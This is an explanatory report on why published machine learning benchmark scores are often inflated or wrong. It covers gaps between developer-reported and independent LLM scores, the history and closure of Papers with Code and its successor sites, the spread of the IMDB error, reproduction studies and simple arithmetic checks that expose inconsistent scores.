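None of the differences is statistically significant, even for Llama 4 Maverick, which belongs to the family that Meta had tested heavily on the Arena. Mistral had not published a figure, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. The test is too small to detect a gap of much less than 5 points for a single model, but it would have revealed large exaggerations.

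Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, and Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify them because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison by SPAR research fellow Sam Donahue, found a larger average gap. It matched 194 scores reported by developers with independent scores for the same model and benchmark, mostly from public databases such as Artificial Analysis's. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

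The average gap does not measure dishonesty, because a minority of large gaps pulls it up and some of them may reflect different settings. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks and judged whether the test conditions were comparable. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which versions of a model it selected. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to compare.

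A developer can also report every score correctly and still make a model look better than it is by choosing favorable benchmarks. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but it was level with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on a set of benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models it seemed to match in DeepSeek's report.

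| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with unpublished questions. One explanation is that developers train their models on the public tests or similar material. But the model was also about 14 points behind on a public set of hacking exercises, so the kind of task probably matters as well. CAISI's agent software and computing limits may also have suited the American models better.

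The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI reproduced the model's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 (maths). Z.ai had also placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Independent scores are not interchangeable either. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, agent software and compute limits. It also averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, so its 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro does not belong in a table of the Foundation's official scores.

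## Papers with Code: a public leaderboard, its closure and its copies

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked the scores they reported. From 2018 to 2025, researchers could often look up the best score on a benchmark there. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in July 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019. By then it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to an overview by Coursera, an online course company.

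Papers with Code later grew much larger. *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), from CodeSOTA, a site that wants to replace it, puts its peak at 79,817 papers, 9,327 leaderboards and 5,628 datasets. At least the dataset count is too low, because Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, a copy of the Papers with Code data, has about 15,000.

### How a score got onto the site

Each entry consisted of a task, a dataset, a metric and a value. For example, the paper that introduced the image classifier EfficientNet would yield the entry "image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844". All entries with the same task, dataset and metric formed one leaderboard.

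Volunteers supplied many of the entries, and the site had no central editorial team. Its developers also wrote *sota extractor*, a program that gathered scores from other public leaderboards with free licences. A score could therefore pass from a paper to one list and from there to Papers with Code without anyone having to run the method.

Four fields are often too few to show whether two scores are comparable. The developers of Wizwand, a newer leaderboard site, started with the Papers with Code data and a similar structure. They found that "ImageNet" in a paper could mean the validation images or the test images, pictures 224 or 512 pixels wide, or a random sample of 50,000 images. They tried adding fields for these differences, but the scheme became either too complex to maintain or too incomplete to trust. In their view, the worst outcome was that the software would silently merge results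 that should not be compared.

### Reading scores with software

Papers appeared faster than volunteers could enter them, so the site's team built software to extract results. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that works from a paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which researchers write most machine learning papers. The program sets aside tables without results, such as lists of settings, then decides whether each cell in the remaining tables names a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model or somebody else's, using passages of the paper that mention the same words.

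Next, AxCell matches each number to one of the leaderboards it knows. It looks for clues in the table, the caption, the abstract and the rest of the text, and weighs them by how specific they are. A word that could refer to 50 datasets counts for little, while "SST-2", the short name of one particular dataset, counts for a lot. The probability that a number belongs to a leaderboard is proportional to

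P(leaderboard) × P(clue 1 | leaderboard) × P(clue 2 | leaderboard) × …

with an allowance for clues that turn up by accident.

Finally, the program discards scores that the paper reports for other people's models, along with low-confidence matches. If several scores remain for one leaderboard, it keeps the best.

Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell on 516 papers in which annotators had marked 2,802 results. Of the complete entries AxCell produced, 37.4% were right (its precision), and it found 23.2% of the marked results (its recall). These figures imply that it produced about 1,740 entries, got about 650 right and missed more than 2,100 results. It was still a large improvement on the best earlier system, scoring 25.8 against 7.5 on an older test using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

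These error rates were too high for the program to fill the site unattended, so a person pointed to a cell in a table and the program suggested five leaderboards it might belong to. Given correctly labelled tables and a hand-made list of clue words, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of speech recognition results and 97% of results on labelling the regions of an image. The program's first choice was right about three times in four. The person then had to confirm the match, which showed only that the entry agreed with the paper.

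AxCell discards scores for other people's models, so leaderboard entries come from the papers that introduced the methods. This keeps out copied baselines, but it would also keep out most corrections, because a correction is usually a score for somebody else's model. AxCell also keeps only the best score per leaderboard, which favours scores that are too high.

### The IMDB entry

The IMDB leaderboard took in a correction but missed part of it. A joining error had inflated the 2019 score of 97.42%, and Bingyu and Arefyev published the corrected 93.68% in May 2022. Papers With Code 2, a site built from the archive, lists four results from Bingyu and Arefyev, including the old method at 93.68%, marked "re-evaluated". A person probably added that row, because AxCell on its own would have dropped it as another team's model and kept only Bingyu and Arefyev's best result, 95.94%.

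The stored Papers with Code page for the 2019 paper ranks only the document vectors, at 93.13%, a score the error had not affected, but the abstract on the page still gives 97.42%. The site's download page lists abstracts and evaluation tables as separate files, which would explain the mismatch, because a volunteer could change a score without changing the abstract.

It is unknown when the 97.42% row first appeared on the leaderboard or when somebody removed it, because a snapshot shows the leaderboard only on the day it was made. Bingyu and Arefyev still called the 97.42% result the current state of the art on 26 May 2022, and the archive's files, dated the end of July 2025, contain the corrected row. The correction therefore reached the site at some point in those 38 months.

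### The closure in July 2025

Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 or 25 July 2025 without notice. Visitors got error messages and garbled text, and nobody answered their questions on the project's GitHub page. On 26 July the address led to GitHub, according to CSPaper, a forum for computer science researchers. Soon afterwards it led to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page that lists popular papers with their code. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, had announced a partnership with Meta the day after the closure.

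Trending Papers helps people find papers and code but does not rank scores by task. Hugging Face has separate leaderboards for that, which Coursera describes as focused on reproducible evaluation. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 audit, a company called VIDRAFT looked at 1,108 rows on 44 official leaderboards and found none marked as verified. Model developers upload these scores to their own pages, and Hugging Face assembles the rankings from them. VIDRAFT is a competitor, with its own entry first on 11 of the 44. An unmarked score may still be right, but readers have no more assurance of that than readers of Papers with Code had.

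Other operators have stopped updating their leaderboards. The American research institute Ai2 announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new ones.

### What happens to a correction after the copying

Papers with Code published its data under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it, so the data survived when the site closed. The files on GitHub were last updated on 8 September 2025, and Hugging Face's archive has the versions from the end of July. Several new sites started from these files.

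On the old site, someone could correct an entry and every later visitor would see the change. If a team corrects its paper, the ACL Anthology can update its record, but a file downloaded in 2025 will stay the same unless its owner hears of the correction and makes the same edit. Mistakes that were in the data at the closure, such as the ConvKB mean rank entered as a reciprocal rank, stay in the copies for the same reason.

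The 2019 method now has different scores in different places.

| Source | Date | Score for the 2019 combination |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAI | August 2025 | 93.68%, marked "re-evaluated" |
| ACL Anthology record for Thongtan and Phienthrakul | February 2026 | 93.68% in the abstract, with the original version still available |
| Papers With Code 2 | April 2026 | 93.68%, marked "re-evaluated" |
| Wizwand | June 2026 | 97.42%, ranked first |

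Some other copies made from the data still showed the old abstract in 2026.

Wizwand's error probably has a different origin. Its IMDB ranking lists *DV-ngrams-cosine + NB-weighted BON* first at 97.42% and has a row at 93.68% in 37th place. The ranking also contains all eight scores from the main table in Bingyu and Arefyev's paper, some of them dated May 2022, when the paper came out. That table includes 97.42, marked as incorrect. Wizwand's software probably copied the number from the table without the mark. If so, Wizwand took the error from the paper that corrected it and put it back at the top of a leaderboard four years after the paper came out.

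Wizwand released its second version in February 2026. It now uses Google's Gemini models to read the papers, describe each dataset in plain language and check whether two results belong in the same ranking. This addresses the problem with "ImageNet". The developers estimate that 1–2% of results still contain an error from extraction or merging.

That is a large improvement on AxCell, although the two figures come from different tests. But a ranking of 100 scores would still have one or two wrong entries. A score that is four points too high will often come first, where readers mostly look, while one that is wrongly low goes unnoticed in the middle of the list. The error rate among first places can therefore be much higher than the average. Wizwand's page for Bingyu and Arefyev includes their abstract, which calls 97.42% invalid, so the software had the information it needed.

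### The revived Papers with Code

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new site under the old name at a slightly different address. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards. Rogge began with prominent papers he knew were state of the art and with the models in Hugging Face's main software library. A week after the launch, he counted about 3,000 results (Rogge 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*).

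Anyone can submit a paper, including one that exists only as a blog post or a code repository, and AI fills in its tasks, code links and scores. Rogge wrote on Hacker News (2026), a forum for programmers, that "for now I'm the one verifying results", but did not say what this involved. One person could check 3,000 figures against the papers they came from, but could not re-run the systems behind them. This is much the same check as on the old site, except that software reads the papers and one reviewer replaces many volunteers. Rogge's choice of well-known papers should keep out obscure mistakes, but it might not keep out one like the IMDB result, which was a record from a major conference.

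The new site also shows a banner above a paper's abstract when the paper has a predecessor or a follow-up. Rogge's examples are successive versions of a model, such as DINOv2. The same banner could lead readers from a paper to its correction if someone recorded the link. The old site's page for the 2019 paper did not link to its correction.

Three months after the launch, Rogge (2026), in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search on Papers with Code*, described a search tool for the site that AI agents can use directly. An agent could look up a baseline with it and copy the result into a new comparison without anyone opening the original paper.

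### CodeSOTA and the word "verified"

CodeSOTA makes the strongest promise of the successors. Its article on the closure states that every submission comes with code, a fixed software environment and a recorded random seed, and that "If it does not run, the row does not publish." The same article makes an exception for models available only through a company's paid service, whose scores CodeSOTA lists with a source and a date.

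CodeSOTA's own documentation describes a looser practice. CodeSOTA's *Can You Trust This Data?* defines five labels:

- "Self-tested" means that CodeSOTA ran the model itself.
- "Verified" can mean an official leaderboard, reproducible code or "peer-reviewed paper with verifiable claims".
- "Paper-claimed" is for scores from papers that are not yet on an official leaderboard.
- "Pending verification" is for recent announcements, which CodeSOTA removes after 30 days if nobody confirms them.
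- "Vendor-claimed" is for scores that only the model's seller has reported.

On CodeSOTA, only the label "self-tested" guarantees that the site ran anything. In June 2026, its *imdb-m* leaderboard, for a set of film reviews, had two scores, 54.8 and 52.8, both taken from published papers and labelled "verified". CodeSOTA also listed the leaderboard under document OCR, which is about reading text from scanned images.

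CodeSOTA's *The Data Flywheel* reports that CodeSOTA took over 1,519 results on 146 datasets from Papers with Code. It mentions running benchmarks in-house but lists automated verification among the planned features.

CodeSOTA also has a commercial service, which its home page, *AI task routing*, offered in November 2026. The service picks a model for a customer's task based on the scores in CodeSOTA's registry. CodeSOTA states that it takes no money from model developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still gains if customers believe its scores are more reliable than other people's. On the same page, it sensibly advises readers to distinguish reported results from reproduced ones and to test a model on their own examples.

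Even the strict version of the promise would not have excluded the IMDB error, because Thongtan and Phienthrakul's code was public and ran. Their paper had also passed peer review, so the score would have counted as "verified" under CodeSOTA's definition.

### Did the site do more good than harm?

Before Papers with Code, finding a strong baseline meant searching through papers that often disagreed. Kardas and colleagues cite ten papers on language modelling submitted to one conference in 2018. The best baselines in two of them differed by more than 50 points on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With a public ranking, a reviewer could quickly see that a baseline was far too weak. The recommender papers on MovieLens, which used baselines that were too weak for years, show why such a check is useful.

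The links between papers and code, of which the archive has about 300,000, also made results easier to check. On Hacker News, the former Facebook manager who bought the site recalled how "frustratingly inefficient" research had been before it, and regretted that the company had "let the original community resource rot". He is not a neutral source, but nobody in that discussion argued that researchers had been better off without the site.

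However, a ranking sorted by score puts inflated results near the top, where most people will see them, even though they get no more scrutiny than other results. The number of papers that copied a wrong score from Papers with Code is unknown, because authors normally cite the original paper even if they found the number on a leaderboard. Researchers also copied wrong scores before the site existed, as they did with Paragraph Vector in 2017, a year before it launched.

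The site was also easier to correct than the papers it drew on, because volunteers could change an entry. *Big Bird*'s table still has 97.4, while the IMDB leaderboard had the corrected score before it closed. Volunteers can no longer make such corrections, but the scores are still in circulation. Among the new sites, CodeSOTA invites readers to report a wrong score from its row in the table, but a report there doesn't correct the same score on Wizwand or in the archive.

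## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the eight cases in the table, four involve particular published scores: IMDB, Paragraph Vector, gzip and the knowledge graph models. The other four describe practices across a whole field or website, so some columns do not apply to them.

| Case | Error | Size | Time until a public objection | What exposed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
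| IMDB, 2019 | Code joined halves of different reviews with the same label | 97.42%, corrected to 93.68% | 2 years 10 months | Outsiders studying the public code | Yes, in the paper; some copies keep the old score |
| Paragraph Vector, 2014 | Probably test reviews sorted by label | 92.58%, against 88.7–89.8% in other groups' tests | Under two years | Re-implementation by a group that included an original author | None |
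| gzip, 2023 | A tie counted as correct if either label was right; one test set equal to its training set | 2.2–13.7 points on 11 of 12 datasets | Weeks | Re-implementation and study of the public code | On the lead author's blog only |
| Knowledge graphs, 2017–2019 | Correct answer placed first among ties; one model also leaked test facts | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.396–0.523, corrected to 0.150–0.243 | At most about two years | Uneven gains on two benchmarks, then re-runs with other tie rules | In some later tables and leaderboards |
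| Recommenders | Badly tuned or faulty baselines | Error of one MovieLens baseline 0.0564 too high | Three years or more for that baseline | Retuning of old methods | Does not apply: many papers, no single record |
| Machine translation | Copied BLEU scores with different settings | About 1 point between settings, up to 1.8 | Does not apply: a practice, not a publication | Scoring one output in several ways | Does not apply |
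| Language model releases | Copied scores and different test conditions | Developers' scores 5.0 points above independent ones on average | Two days for Reflection 70B; otherwise does not apply | Independent tests | New scores from the supplier for Reflection 70B; otherwise does not apply |
| Papers with Code | Scores copied from papers without a re-run | Does not apply: as large as the error in the source | Does not apply | Comparison with the source papers | Possible until July 2025; the copies now disagree |

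Most of these errors made a new method look better than it was, by raising its own score or lowering its rivals' scores. But in machine translation, a mismatch in BLEU settings can help either the new method or its rivals.

Researchers probably look harder for bugs when a new method scores far below expectations than when it beats the record. Nobody has documented this for the eight cases, but such selective checking would lead researchers to fix many of the errors that hurt a new method before publication.

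The cases differ most in how long the error lasted. Publicity seems to matter more to this than the size of the error. The gzip and IMDB scores were off by about the same amount, but critics challenged the more publicized gzip scores within weeks, and Reflection 70B fits the same pattern. Publicity did less to bring about corrections, since the widely known Paragraph Vector paper has none.

Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, and they include only errors that someone found. Undetected errors could be older than any in the table, so these durations probably understate how long a wrong score usually lasts.

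### Why inflated scores collect at the top

An inflated score tends to end up in first place, as it did in Wizwand's IMDB ranking, while a score that is too low goes unnoticed in the middle of the list. The inflated score stays at the top until someone finds the error or a better method passes it, so a larger error tends to last longer. On IMDB, no method has clearly passed 97.42% in seven years.

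Even a low error rate can spoil many leaderboards in this way. Suppose that 2% of all entries are badly inflated and that a leaderboard has 48 entries. The chance that all 48 are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 48 times, so

chance of at least one badly inflated entry = 1 − 0.98^48 ≈ 1 − 0.38 = 62%

If a badly inflated entry always takes first place, the top score is wrong on 62% of such leaderboards, although only 2% of all entries are wrong. A reader who picks the top row is therefore 31 times as likely to get a wrong score as one who picks a row at random.

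The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how common badly inflated scores are. With 1%, the result is 38%, and with 5% it is 91%.
- The errors are independent of each other. In practice researchers reuse code, as they did with ConvKB's evaluation program. If the 48 entries came from 24 pairs of papers with shared code, the chance would fall to 38%, but each affected leaderboard would have two wrong entries.
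- The inflation is large enough to reach the top. Four extra points do not matter at the top if the method is really ten points behind.

Luck has a similar effect even when nobody makes a mistake. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) describes an imaginary contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each contestant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but with 1,000 contestants there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does. That person would seem to have invented a way to predict coin tosses.

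They also simulated more realistic contests. If 1,000 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested on 3,000 examples, the best score is 91.7% on average. This makes a better method hard to notice. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be significantly better than any one of the others by the usual standard, but it has only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%.

The effect is smaller when the test set is larger or when the classifiers make similar mistakes. When the simulated classifiers made similar mistakes and also varied somewhat in true accuracy, the average top score fell to 91.0%. Luck matters even less on IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews. By a rough calculation, the best of 48 methods that each have a true accuracy of 95% would score about 95.3%. Luck could explain a lead of a few tenths of a point, but not the 3.74 points that the IMDB bug added.

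Møllersen and Holsbø conclude that the state of the art should mean the true accuracy of the best method, which is usually lower than the best score. They estimated this for a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases. The winner scored 91.16%, and they put the best true accuracy at about 90.5%. Their method overestimated it in most of their simulations, so the real figure may be lower still.

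Chance and overuse of a test set do not always change a ranking. Møllersen and Holsbø cite researchers who built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the best methods kept their order. A bug in one paper's evaluation code can change the order, because it raises one method's score and leaves the others unchanged.

### What researchers gain from a re-run

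Researchers build careers on new methods and can often publish one without much evidence that the new part helps. Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new design or training technique in 28 of the 40 sampled release reports. For 19 claims, the developers compared the model with and without the new part while holding its size and data fixed. For 34, they offered no comparison. Only 4 of the 40 reports mention more than one training run. Untested claims may still be true, and the counts are approximate because a single language model decided how to classify 33 of the 73 claims.

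Checking someone else's result takes far more work than copying the reported number. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and allowed up to 40 hours for each. They completed every experiment for only three papers and ran out of time on twelve. None of the three experiments from the Paragraph Vector paper, one of the 22, gave a result within the limit.

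Running one baseline on one benchmark is less work than reproducing a whole paper, but at 10 hours each, ten baselines would take two and a half working weeks, while copying ten scores takes minutes. Belz and colleagues excluded copied baselines from their review of reproduction studies and described such cases as "countless".

Copying a published score is also safer for researchers than re-running the method. If the copied score is wrong, the mistake belongs to the original paper. A researcher who re-runs a rival's method and gets a lower score than the published one has to convince reviewers that the test was fair. Reviewers have good reason to be sceptical, given how often researchers in recommender systems ran baselines badly.

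Researchers who cannot match the top entry tend to suspect their own work, and they are often right. Hidasi and Czapp checked six reimplementations of GRU4Rec, and all six differed from the original. Raff attributed his failures to reproduce papers to unclear notation and to missing steps, formulas and settings, and he rarely suspected that a result was false. That may be a fair judgment of those papers, but a researcher who explains every failure this way will also miss a wrong score. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

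Researchers who publish a failed check may get little credit. Ankel-Peters and Fiala, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that appeared as comments in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited them, and citations of the original papers did not change even when the comments identified substantive problems. Economics has different habits from machine learning, though, and the recommender field's reproducibility track shows that a conference can reward replications.

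### What reviewers miss

The IMDB and gzip papers had both passed peer review. To see how many mistakes get through peer review, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the leading conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

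Most of these mistakes were minor. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of them by hand and confirmed 263. They considered 86 of those substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. That share is probably too high for papers in general, since the 316 came from papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive. But the checker found only 60% of the mistakes they had planted in their own papers, so the published papers may contain more mistakes than it reported.

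About 9% of the flagged mistakes were in tables or figures. The checker read only the papers and ran no code. It would have had little chance of finding the IMDB bug, because the paper's abstract and results table both gave 97.42%.

Language models now also review papers, especially for writers who use AI agents to draft and revise them. In a November 2026 test, Nguyen and Bagci (*PaperAnchor*, 2026) had three Claude models review several versions of each of 60 papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. In one version, Nguyen and Bagci had changed five numbers in the text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper.

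More than nine in ten reviews of the altered version quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the original quoted the same value by coincidence. Yet the reviewers lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper (3.8 to 4.8 points).

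The scores changed little in response to any of the edits, not only wrong numbers. When Nguyen and Bagci deleted the experiments section and every table, the largest model, Opus 5.5, took off about 6 points, Sonnet 5.5 about 2.5, and Haiku 5.5 none. Their main planned comparison was between five wrong numbers and five deleted ones, and they had decided in advance to count only reviewers who took off at least 10 points for missing evidence. None did, so they call that test inconclusive.

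An editor would still learn about the wrong numbers from the full reviews, but not from the scores alone. The task was also easier than finding the errors in the eight cases, because the planted numbers contradicted others in the same paper. A reviewer can detect a wrong score that is consistent throughout a paper only by looking at the code or running the method. The test provides little evidence about human reviewers, whom Nguyen and Bagci did not study.

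### How claims fare when someone checks them

Most published results seem to hold up at least roughly, but studies measure this so differently that their percentages are hard to compare.

Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 papers, using a fairly loose definition of success. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three quarters of its claims, and as a last resort he accepted figures within 10% of the published ones. Under the 10% test alone, 93.68% would count as a successful reproduction of 97.42%, so his success rate is a poor guide to how many benchmark scores are off by a few points.

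Reproducing a result often depended on information missing from the paper. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. The year of publication made no significant difference, so his data don't show that results have become harder to reproduce. But he worked alone and chose many of the papers for a software library he was writing, which included well-known methods that others had already reproduced.

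Gundersen and colleagues had a lower success rate with their 22 papers, which date from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They reproduced half of them, six fully and five partly. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven papers with shared code and data (86%), and with five of the fifteen with only data available (33%). Because the first group had only seven papers, one more failure would have lowered its rate to 71%.

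*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, applies the 86% and 33% success rates to a much larger set of papers, according to whether each one shared code and data. It estimates that the number of reproducible AI papers rose from about 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024. Sharing has certainly become more common, but the success rates come from only 22 older papers, so the estimate is much less certain than a figure as exact as 7,265 would normally be.

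Belz and colleagues looked at individual scores in language processing instead of whole papers. They report that 14.03% of scores were identical (77 of 549), but the total includes 36 attempts that produced no score. Without those attempts, the share is 15.0% (77 of 513).

The other 436 scores differed, and 258 of them (59.2%) were worse than the original. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if only chance were at work and the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, since many come from the same papers, but the result suggests that published scores tend to be somewhat too high. Most of the differences were modest. About three fifths were larger than 1% of the original score, and a quarter were larger than 5%.

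Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful reproduction. Belz and colleagues describe four groups that tried to reproduce the same paper on grading essays. All four found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

The most detailed recent figures come from Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*. They collected 1,463 scores from the main tables of 36 papers with public code that the machine learning conference ICML singled out in 2026. Under their protocol, five people each re-ran the code for a score, and the published figure passed if it was consistent with the spread of the five results.

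| Outcome | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score fits the new results | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Code ran, but the results do not fit | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken code or other obstacles | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Of the 1,212 scores that the researchers could measure, 15% did not match, though some of these may have been too low rather than inflated. The test was lenient where results varied a lot. For 328 of the accepted scores, the highest and lowest of the five results differed by more than 10% of the published figure. Because everyone ran the original code, a bug like the one in the IMDB evaluation would normally have passed as a match. The study covers only each paper's own method, so it gives no information about copied baselines.

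AI agents have begun to do such checks. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent got at least a partial result in 67% of its runs on papers that required retraining a model, and the weakest did so in 27%. No agent fully reproduced most of these papers, even though the original researchers had released the necessary materials.

A reproduced score can still be wrong. Belz and colleagues describe a team that rebuilt six systems from a 2018 contest on understanding arguments. One score was identical, the other five were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking did not change. But the contest's test data contained accidental clues to the answers, and the systems scored much lower when the team tested them on a corrected version.

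### Citations of work that failed to replicate

Evidence from other fields suggests that researchers keep citing results that failed a check, which could keep wrong scores in use. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that held up, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of a sample of later citations acknowledged the failure.

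Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, which also attract more citations. They concede that they cannot test this with their data.

The finding that nonreplicable papers are cited more than replicable ones became distorted as others copied it. According to the press release, papers that cannot be replicated are "cited 153 times more". *Could science be heading in the wrong direction?*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, then put the figure at over 150 times. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog with the same title as the study, points out that 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a multiple. In the same post, Carol Ting objects to the study's yes-or-no labels for replicability, since a replication that misses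 the threshold for statistical significance does not prove that the original result was false.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputes the finding itself. He found 139 cases in the published data, not 80, and could not reconcile the two numbers. He also objects to the statistical model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In the data, the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. His own model, which treats each field separately and follows citations year by year, showed no link between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine, papers that replicated received more citations.

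Raff then applied the model to the machine learning papers he had tried to reproduce himself. The ones he had reproduced received more citations, as did those with public code. Papers with more tables were also cited more, which he suggests may be because later researchers can easily reuse the results. If so, papers gain citations for having scores that are easy to copy, whether or not the scores are right. Reproducible computer models in biology are also cited more. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports an average lead of 3.4 citations for reproducible work from 2013 to 2020.

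These results are encouraging, but they do not quite fit the eight cases. Raff counted a machine learning paper as a failure if he could not rebuild its method well enough to confirm its claims. The IMDB, gzip and ConvKB scores could easily be reproduced by rerunning the original code, but the problem was what they measured.

In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication, rather than comparing different papers with each other. They estimated how many citations each paper would otherwise have received. Failed replication was associated with a 14% drop in citations, which grew over time. The researchers could not rule out other causes, such as a general loss of interest in a topic. Even if the failed replications caused the whole drop, the average paper still received 20.8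 citations a year instead of 24.1.

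## Practices that bring errors to light

Finding a wrong score can take anywhere from five minutes with a calculator to weeks of re-implementation. No single check would have caught every error in the eight cases, because some arose in the scoring rule and others in the data files, a baseline's settings, or a copied number.

### Arithmetic on the published scores

When a paper combines two methods, readers can compare the combination's mistakes with those of the better method alone. That comparison would have cast doubt on the 2019 IMDB score, though an unusually large gain only suggests an error.

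Readers can also check whether a score is possible given the size of the test set. The 2023 gzip paper lists 500 test texts for its Filipino dataset and reports an accuracy of 97.9% for BERT. No single run on 500 texts can score 97.9%, because 489 correct answers make 97.8% and 490 make 98.0%. An average over several runs could, so the figure alone does not prove an error. In this case, the program had used 4,015 test texts.

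*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turned this idea into a systematic test for classifiers that sort examples into positive and negative. The usual metrics for such a classifier depend only on how many positive and negative examples the test set has and how many of each the classifier got right. A paper normally gives the size of the test set. If no possible counts of right answers produce all the printed scores, allowing for rounding, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

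*mlscorecheck* (2023), a paper on their free software for the test, has an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier's accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score is 0.4894. The sensitivity means that it found 81 positives and missed 19. The accuracy means that it got 931 of the 1,100 examples right, so it must have been right on 850 negatives and wrong on 150. That leaves only one possible F1 score:

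F1 = 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 162 / 331 = 0.4894

If the paper had printed 0.4984, with two digits swapped, no counts would fit. A computer can try all 101 × 1,001 combinations. For larger test sets, Fazekas and Kovács take each possible number of correct positives and calculate which numbers of correct negatives would fit.

One test is whether a reported accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. It catches misprints, undisclosed changes to the test set and metrics defined in an unusual way. It raises no false alarms, but wrong scores can pass it. An accuracy of 97.42% on IMDB, for example, passes because it is exactly 24,355 correct answers out of 25,000.

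Undisclosed differences in scoring turned out to be common in research on programs that mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers compare these programs on the same 20 test images, from a collection called DRIVE. Only a disc in the middle of each image shows the eye, and the remaining 30% or so of the pixels obviously contain no vessels. Some researchers scored only the disc and others the whole image, usually without saying which. A program that gets 95% of the disc right scores about 96.5% on the whole image, because the pixels outside the disc are easy to label correctly.

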